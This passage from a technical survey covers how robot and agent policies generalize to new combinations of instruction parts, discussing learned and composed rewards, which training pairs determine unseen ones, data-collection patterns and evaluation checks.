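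Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, had GPT-4o write the detectors too. It takes a task description and a picture of the environment and produces the machine, Python code for each detector, and a short instruction for each state, such as "pick up a blue key". A second copy of the model critiques the result over several rounds, and a person can also check it. Code works well as a detector in simulation, where object positions are available as data. For camera images, the code would have to call another model, which could make mistakes.

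The agent receives the environment's own reward as well as the machine's, so a faulty machine does not completely determine what the agent learns. In a game similar to Minecraft, the environment gave a reward only for mining a diamond. An ordinary agent made almost no progress, but one that also received the machine's rewards for wood, stone and iron along the way learned the whole task.

The policy also takes the instruction for the machine's current state as input. An agent trained on two tasks completed a third, which combined sub-goals from both, without further training. This is the paper's only zero-shot test of a new combination, and one task isn't enough to estimate how often such transfer works.

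The researchers tested the quality of the machines by having openly available language models write them for 1,000 tasks and another language model judge the results. Larger models were correct much more often. Some models were better at designing the machine than at writing the detector code.

### One network for the whole instruction

The end-to-end approach needs no list of symbols. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, trained a network to watch a video of a robot, read an instruction and estimate how much of the task the robot has completed. If $R(o_{1:t},z)$ is the estimate after $t$ frames of a video with $T$ frames, and $z$ is the instruction, the network minimizes

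$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(R(o_{1:t},z)-\frac{t}{T}\Big)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(o^{\text{other}}_{1:t},z)^2.$$

The first part makes the estimate rise steadily from 0 to 1 during a successful demonstration. The second makes it zero for a video of a different task.

Successful demonstrations contain no examples of failure, so the researchers also play parts of them backwards. A video of a robot grasping a cup then looks like one of a robot dropping it, and the network learns to lower its estimate when that happens. The training data were five demonstrations of each of 20 simulated tasks, plus about 356,000 recordings from a public collection of robot data.

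On 17 unseen tasks, the estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with actual progress in successful demonstrations, compared with 0.64 for the best earlier method. When the researchers ranked videos of failures, near-successes and successes by estimated reward, the ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the correct order. This fell to 0.56 without the reversed videos.

They then used the reward to train policies on eight unseen tasks, chosen because the policies already behaved reasonably on them without having been trained for them. Success averaged 79% after 100,000 steps, about twice the rate with the best alternative reward. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice on five tasks raised average success from 12% to 68%.

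A person watched the robot during training and signalled each success, which gave the agent a bonus and ended the attempt. The learned reward was therefore not the only means of detecting when the task was finished, and it played a role similar to shaping in Ground-Compose-Reinforce. The learned reward was still necessary, because simulated agents that received only the success signal almost never learned the new tasks.

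These tests also provide little evidence about recombination. Many of the unseen tasks needed new movements, such as closing a door after training on opening one. The mismatched videos in training come from unrelated tasks, so a network can learn to reject a video of towel folding for "put the orange cup on the red plate" without learning to reject one where the cup goes on a blue plate. Testing for that would require videos where the robot satisfies all but one part of the instruction.

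### An earlier reward that kept learning

AGILE, a 2018 system by Bahdanau and colleagues, did as well on held-out instructions as on trained ones, helped by a reward network assembled from smaller modules to match each instruction. For "put a red circle north of a blue square", the outputs of "red" and "circle" feed into "north of", along with those of "blue" and "square". The modules learned together from examples of complete instructions, so the reward falls between an end-to-end one and a composed one. A network without this structure reached 97.5% when trained on all the instructions, but the held-out test appears to have used the modular version.

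During the first 20 million training steps, 20% to 50% of the rewards from AGILE's reward network were false positives. The agent still learned faster than one trained by the same basic method on the true reward, perhaps because the false positives gave it easier goals at first.

The false alarms did no lasting harm because the reward network kept learning. It used the agent's own states as examples of unfinished tasks, so if the agent exploited a false alarm, the resulting examples soon helped correct it. A network that stays fixed while the agent trains, like the one in Ground-Compose-Reinforce, can't be corrected this way.

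The same method becomes a problem once the agent is good, because the reward network still treats the agent's states as failures when many are real successes. Bahdanau and colleagues dealt with this by discarding the 75% of the agent's states that looked most like successes, and the network's accuracy then peaked at 99.5%. When they discarded fewer, the agent learned faster at first but got worse after 100 to 200 million steps. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) also found that this problem significantly impeded learning.

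### When the reward, the policy or both are wrong

Suppose someone tells a robot to put the cream cheese on the cabinet, a combination new to both its policy and its reward. The table shows the likely effects of further training on that reward.

| | Policy puts it on the cabinet | Policy puts it in the bowl |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward is right** | Keeps the correct behaviour | Can correct the mistake |
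| **Reward is wrong** | Can destroy the correct behaviour | Reinforces the mistake or replaces it with another |

More training can repair a wrong policy if the reward is right, as it partly did for AGILE's policy after red squares became immovable. But the agent has to earn the reward at least occasionally. In DrawerWorld, agents trained with the composed reward but without shaping never learned anything. Zhang and colleagues also found that ReWiND did not help a policy that confidently did the wrong task, partly because their training method kept the policy close to its earlier behaviour and partly because bad habits take a long time to unlearn.

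If the policy is right but the reward is wrong, more training will probably make the policy worse. Rewarding the robot for putting cream cheese in the bowl will teach it to stop going to the cabinet, particularly if the bowl is easier to reach. A reward that only fails to detect successes is less directly misleading, but it stops reinforcing the correct behaviour. AGILE's performance, for example, declined late in training because its reward network was learning to reject states in which the agent had succeeded.

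When the policy and the reward are wrong in the same way, the robot puts the cream cheese in the bowl and receives full reward. Further training makes this mistake more consistent, while the measured reward looks excellent. The directly learned reward in DrawerWorld had much the same result. If the policy and the reward are wrong in different ways, training replaces the policy's mistake with whatever behaviour the reward wrongly scores highly.

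A high reward score doesn't show whether a policy has learned the task or learned to exploit an error in the reward. Li and colleagues could tell the difference because their simulator also gave them the true reward. With a real robot, a person would have to check a sample of attempts, including some that meet every goal but one. If the reward combines separate detectors, the same check can show which detector was wrong, and retraining it improves the reward for every instruction that uses it.

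## Which training combinations make the others work

After standard fine-tuning on four pairs of matching colours, the robots that Yang and colleagues tested failed in more than 90% of their attempts at the other twelve pairs. Part of the problem was the choice of training pairs, because several rules fit those four but lead to different behaviour on the other twelve.

### Sixteen pairs of cubes and plates

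Suppose a robot has four cubes and four plates, each in yellow, green, red and blue. Suppose also that the right behaviour for cube $o$ and plate $d$ depends on a number with one part for the cube and one for the plate:

$$f(o,d)=a_o+b_d.$$

Logeswaran and colleagues' kitchen agent scored its actions in this way, with one part for the interaction and one for the object.

Training determines the sum for each trained pair, but not how much the cube and the plate each contribute. Suppose the sum is 5 for the yellow cube on the yellow plate and 7 for the green cube on the green plate. If the yellow cube contributes 2 and the green plate 4, the sum for the yellow cube on the green plate should be 6. But the yellow cube could instead contribute 4 and the yellow plate 1, which fits the training data equally well. With the green plate still at 4, the new pair would then get 8.

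A third pair settles the matter. If the green cube on the yellow plate gets 6, then

$$f(\text{yellow},\text{green})=f(\text{yellow},\text{yellow})-f(\text{green},\text{yellow})+f(\text{green},\text{green})=5-6+7=6,$$

because the parts for the yellow plate and the green cube cancel out.

The same cancellation works over longer chains of trained pairs. We can draw each cube and each plate as a point, with a line between two points if training includes that pair. When a chain of lines leads from a cube to a plate, alternately adding and subtracting the trained values along it leaves only the parts for that cube and that plate. If the lines join all eight points into one network, training therefore determines the values of all 16 pairs.

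If the points form two or more separate networks, training doesn't determine the sums for pairs that cross between them. Adding a constant to every cube's part in one network and subtracting it from every plate's part there changes those sums but leaves all the trained sums the same.

Joining eight points takes at least seven lines, since each new line can merge at most two networks. This staircase of seven pairs is enough:

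| | Yellow plate | Green plate | Red plate | Blue plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow cube | trained | | | |
| Green cube | trained | trained | | |
| Red cube | | trained | trained | |
| Blue cube | | | trained | trained |

An L shape, with one cube on every plate and every cube on one plate, is also enough. A larger set of pairs can still fail. Training on all nine pairs of the yellow, green and red cubes and plates, plus the blue cube on the blue plate, covers ten pairs but leaves the other six undetermined.

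The four matching pairs form four separate networks. One solution that fits the demonstrations puts all the information into the cubes' parts, so the robot takes each cube to the plate of the same colour and ignores the word for the plate. Another solution fits equally well but ignores the word for the cube.

### What labelled steps add

CRAFT, Yang and colleagues' training method, splits each demonstration into a picking step and a placing step and labels both steps. In the example, training now gives each cube's part and each plate's part separately. Four demonstrations supply all eight parts, which determine all 16 sums, including the sum for a yellow cube and a green plate, a pair that appears in no demonstration.

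This works only if the right way to do a step doesn't depend on the rest of the instruction. Yang and colleagues assume that, in a given scene, changing a later step never changes the right movement for the current one. This assumption is reasonable for cubes and plates, but it would be wrong for the mug that ASPIRE's programs put in a microwave, because the right way to pick it up depended on where it was going.

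### When the words are linked but the agent still fails

gSCAN's "pull while spinning" passes the network test. Training includes "pull" with "hesitantly", "push" with "hesitantly" and "push" with "while spinning", which together form a chain from "pull" to "while spinning". Ordinary networks still got only about 22% of the answers right.

The agent needs to have learned that an adverb changes the action sequence in the same way whatever the verb, because the correct answer here isn't a sum of separate verb and adverb effects. An agent that hasn't learned this can fit all the training data and still get the new combination wrong.

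Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, prove when this can't happen. They consider outputs of the form

$$f(z)=C\big(\varphi_1(z_1),\dots,\varphi_K(z_K)\big),$$

where each function $\varphi_k$ processes one component $z_k$ and $C$ combines the results. In their running example, each $\varphi_k$ draws a coloured shape and $C$ lays one drawing over the other. A model that fits the training data perfectly will also get every new combination right under these conditions:

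- The model combines its parts with the same function $C$ as the true process, and all the functions are smooth.
- Every value of every component occurs in training.
- Each value occurs in enough different company to reveal its whole effect. If one shape always hides half of another, the training images never show what the hidden half looks like.
- The model's parts agree with the true parts for at least one training example.

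They tested this with networks that draw two shapes from a list of the shapes' properties. In one training set, one shape kept a standard form while the other varied, much like the L pattern. The scores are R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average image.

| Training images | Network | Trained kind of image | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | Ordinary | 0.931 | 0.931 |
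| Random combinations | Draws each shape separately | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| L pattern | Ordinary | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| L pattern | Draws each shape separately | 0.957 | 0.951 |

With the L pattern, both networks learned from the same kind of data and fitted it about equally well, but only the one with the right structure could recombine the shapes. Even that network's score over all combinations fell to 0.589 when the training images always placed the shapes in similar positions, so that one shape hid parts of the other.

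The theorem has limited use for instructions because it assumes that the designer already knows the combining function. Wiedemer and colleagues note that for language, a model would have to learn this function. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since one of their networks generalized well despite violating the third condition.

### What an ordinary learner does with a new pair

In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) analyse kernel models, which represent inputs in a fixed way and predict from each input's similarity to the training examples. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like kernel models. The main assumption is that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share.

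For a trained pair, such a model's output is

$$f=f_1(z_1)+f_2(z_2)+f_{12}(z_1,z_2).$$

The last term is specific to that pair, so the model can memorize any training data. An unseen pair has no such term, so the output is just $f_1(z_1)+f_2(z_2)$, the sum that the cube example assumed. If the right answer for a new pair isn't such a sum, a kernel model can't generalize correctly, however well it did in training.

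When there are three components, the output also includes terms for any two that occurred together in training. A model trained on "cream cheese in the bowl" with one button could reuse what it learned about the cream cheese and bowl together when the instruction names another button.

Even when the right answer is a sum, the pair terms cause trouble. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's examples, the model has to add two hidden numbers from −4 to 4, and training covers the 17 pairs in which at least one number is 0. These pairs form a single network, so they determine the other 64. But the model credits part of each trained answer to the pair term, and this part is missing from new pairs. Its prediction for a new pair is the correct sum multiplied by

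$$m=\frac{pS}{1+(p-2)S},$$

where $p$ is how many numbers training pairs with every other number, and $S$ measures how strongly the model represents each number by itself. With $S=0.4$ and $p=1$, $m$ is two thirds, so the model answers about 4.7 when the correct sum is 7. Raising $p$ to 3 brings $m$ up to 0.86. More varied pairings therefore help even after the training data has determined the answer.

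Lippl and Stachenfeld found a failure similar to the vision shortcut in a task where a cue indicates which of two features determines the answer. When they left the largest group of combinations out of training, the cue alone predicted two thirds of the training answers, and many models relied on it and got every new combination wrong. When they left out fewer combinations, the cue was less predictive and most models generalized.

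Standard image-recognition networks trained on pictures of digits and objects made similar errors. They also gave compressed sums, and they did worse than chance when the cue was a good shortcut. The theory doesn't cover very large models or training that substantially changes how a network represents its inputs.

### Scale and variety

*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) shows that networks with no special structure can do much better if they train on enough combinations. Each artificial task in the study combines a few modules from a larger set. With 16 modules and three per task, the networks reached an R² of 0.95 to 1.00 on held-out tasks. This held whether the researchers specified the task by a code, in words or through examples, although some of these methods required larger networks. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly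 than the total number of tasks.

They also prove that an ordinary network can approximate every task in such a family with a number of neurons proportional to the number of modules, while memorizing the tasks would take exponentially more. The proof does not show that training will find this compact solution.

Scale didn't make up for poor coverage. Generalization was worse when some modules never appeared in training, or when one group of modules never appeared with the rest. In the second case, Redhardt and colleagues prove that different task families can produce identical training data, so no learner could tell which family produced it. Performance also fell when some modules were rare, but not when a few were very common.

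In Wiedemer and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary network failed after training on the L pattern but did well after training on random combinations, so varied pairings can partly replace built-in structure.

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) also found that variety mattered more than volume. They trained networks to recognize two properties of an image, such as colour and shape. Adding images of the same combinations didn't help the networks recognize new combinations, but adding more values of each property and more combinations did. They prove that if a network represents an image as a sum of one part per property, seeing two combinations per value is enough to generalize to the rest. With four values per property, that is eight of the 16 pairs, one more than the minimum in the cube example. The networks learned such representations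 only from highly varied data, and pretrained vision models had them only partly.

*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) trained a robot on a third of all commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. When the vocabulary allowed 180 commands, the robot succeeded at 85.1% of the untrained ones. When it allowed only 48, success fell to 29%, although the robot did equally well on trained commands in both cases. The share of trained commands was the same, but each verb appeared in about ten of them with the larger vocabulary and only four with the smaller one.

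### Which combinations to record

In *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) compared patterns for recording demonstrations. They varied the robot's surroundings, such as the table's texture or an object's position, and gave the robot a goal state instead of a written instruction. They measured effort by counting how many times someone has to change one of these factors.

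In simulation, with two factors of ten values each, covering every combination takes at least 100 changes. The staircase, the L and a plain diagonal were nearly as successful with 20 changes. With five factors, only the staircase did substantially better than choosing combinations at random, and only it improved when the number of demonstrations doubled from 500 to 1,000.

The diagonal's pairs form separate networks, like the matching colours, yet it succeeds, probably because most of these factors shouldn't affect the robot's movements. A robot that learns to ignore the table's texture doesn't need to see each texture with each object position. When both parts of an instruction matter, as with cubes and plates, the diagonal is much riskier.

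Gao and colleagues then had a real robot arm put a fork in a container, varying five factors with four values each. Of the 1,024 possible combinations, they recorded 16, with ten demonstrations each. Sixteen is also the fewest combinations that can determine a sum of five such parts, by the same reasoning that gives seven for two. Some of the policies also learned from BridgeData V2, a large public collection of robot demonstrations.

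| Recorded combinations | With BridgeData V2 | New pairs, same kitchen | Two new kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | yes | 59 of 90 | 24 of 40 |
| L | no | 28 of 90 | 11 of 40 |
| Staircase | yes | not tested | 31 of 40 |
| Staircase | no | not tested | 0 of 40 |
| One combination only | yes | 22 of 90 | 1 of 40 |

Neither varied demonstrations nor earlier robot data was enough on its own. The new kitchens also had unfamiliar worktops, lighting and clutter, so those trials tested more than recombination.

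Success depended on which factors the robot had to combine. With the L pattern and the earlier data, it succeeded in 8 of 9 trials that paired a new fork with a new table texture, but in only 2 of 9 that paired a new fork position with a new table height. Position and height both change how the arm must reach, so combining them requires a grasp the robot has never made. Developers may need to record more combinations in which both factors change the movement.

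### Collecting data where the robot ignores the instruction

If each type of object has its own colour in training, the data don't determine whether the robot should go by colour or by object type, but a pretrained robot will still learn one rule. In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested which part of the instruction it tends to follow. They fine-tuned six models on matched values of two components, such as one colour for each type of object. Then they gave an instruction that no object satisfied, for example "grasp the blue cup" when the scene contained only a blue star and a red cup.

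When π0.5 followed either the colour or the object type, it followed the colour about 79% of the time. Five of the six models (all except OpenVLA-OFT) favoured colour, then object type, position, verb and size, in roughly that order. An AI model judged the videos and agreed with human judges 89% of the time. The test is limited because a robot's response to an impossible request may not predict what it does when the right object is there.

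Qi and colleagues used the ranking to choose training pairs. Their pattern is the staircase plus a column that pairs one value of the neglected component with every value of the dominant one. They tested it on a real arm running GR00T N1.7 in three tasks, each with a 4 × 4 grid of instructions. One task was to put a bun of a given colour into a given steamer basket.

| Pattern | Buns, 100 demonstrations (%) | Buns, 200 (%) | Pizza toppings, 100 (%) | Cups, 100 (%) |
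|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 22.9 | 37.5 | 35.4 | 37.5 |
| Random | 37.5 | 47.9 | 50.0 | 47.9 |
| Staircase and column | 54.2 | 64.6 | 62.5 | 66.7 |

With 100 bun demonstrations, the new pattern did better than both alternatives did with 200. It also beat recording all 16 pairs when the total was 100, probably because each pair then had only about six demonstrations.

These rates cover trained and untrained pairs together, so they overstate how well the robot recombined what it had learned. A pattern that includes more pairs also has an advantage on such a test. The results therefore don't show how much of the gain came from the ranking and how much from a more varied set of pairs.

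In simulation, the pattern usually matched or beat the alternatives. With all five components, it did better with 400 demonstrations than the alternatives did with 800. It did not help with verbs and sizes on π0.5, where it reached 51% and random choice 68%. Size was hard to learn with any pattern, perhaps because words like "smallest" depend on the other objects in the scene.

### Generating the missing demonstrations

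Developers can also fill gaps in the grid without recording anything new. Peng, Lu and Peng (2026), in *Unleashing More Actions via Action Compositional Training for VLA Models*, start from Li's method of blending two trained tasks inside a model. Li used it to steer a robot during the test, whereas their system, ACT-VLA, uses it beforehand to produce training data:

1. The model attempts a new combination while the system blends the two source tasks.
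2. A simulator checks the result, and the system keeps only attempts that succeed within a limited number of steps.
3. The system writes an instruction for the new combination from parts of the two original instructions.
4. A model trains on the resulting demonstrations in the ordinary way.

The system collected 30 to 40 successful attempts per combination. Training on these attempts raised success on recombined LIBERO tasks by 52.7 percentage points in the Spatial suite and 49.0 in the Goal suite, and the robot no longer needed steering.

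Peng and colleagues generated demonstrations for the same combinations that they tested. Those combinations were therefore no longer unseen, and the gains measure how well the system learns combinations chosen for training. To find out whether the extra demonstrations help with other combinations, they would have to generate demonstrations for some combinations and test on the rest. The method also needs a model that can already perform both halves of a combination, as well as a reliable way to check success. On a real robot, that check would probably be a learned reward, which could let failed attempts into the training data.

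### What to measure before trusting an untested combination

A developer can check coverage before training by listing the components, drawing the network of trained pairs and counting its disconnected parts. It also helps to count how often the rarest component occurs and how many different partners it has. A component that always appears with the same partner is a warning sign, even if it appears in thousands of demonstrations.

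The first measurement after training is how often the robot succeeds at each part alone, since a missing skill would make any combination fail. The second is whether the instruction determines what the robot does. ManipScope tests this with changing targets, and Li and colleagues also run each starting state with no instruction, which reveals the robot's habit in that scene. If the habit matches the request, success is no evidence that the robot understood it.

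It also helps to record which object the robot moves in failed attempts. In eleven ManipScope scenes that required choosing an object, the robot moved the wrong one in 84.6% of failures. Training pairs in which the correct object depends on the instruction might prevent such failures, but more grasping practice would do little.

A developer with access to the network's internal activity can test whether a simple linear classifier can read each component from it. In Redhardt and colleagues' artificial tasks, the components were easier to read in networks that generalized better. The relationship was weaker in four image generators, where readability accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in success between types of prompt. If the classifier can't find a component, the network may have lost that information. Finding a component is less conclusive, because the network may not use it. In π0.5,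 for example, attention followed objects to new positions, but the arm usually went to the old ones.

The most direct evidence comes from testing a varied sample of held-out combinations, including some in which both components change the movement. Each test needs many trials, because even 20 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14% at 95% confidence. The sample also needs many different combinations, because success can vary widely with the objects named, as it did when Wu and colleagues replaced orange juice with milk.
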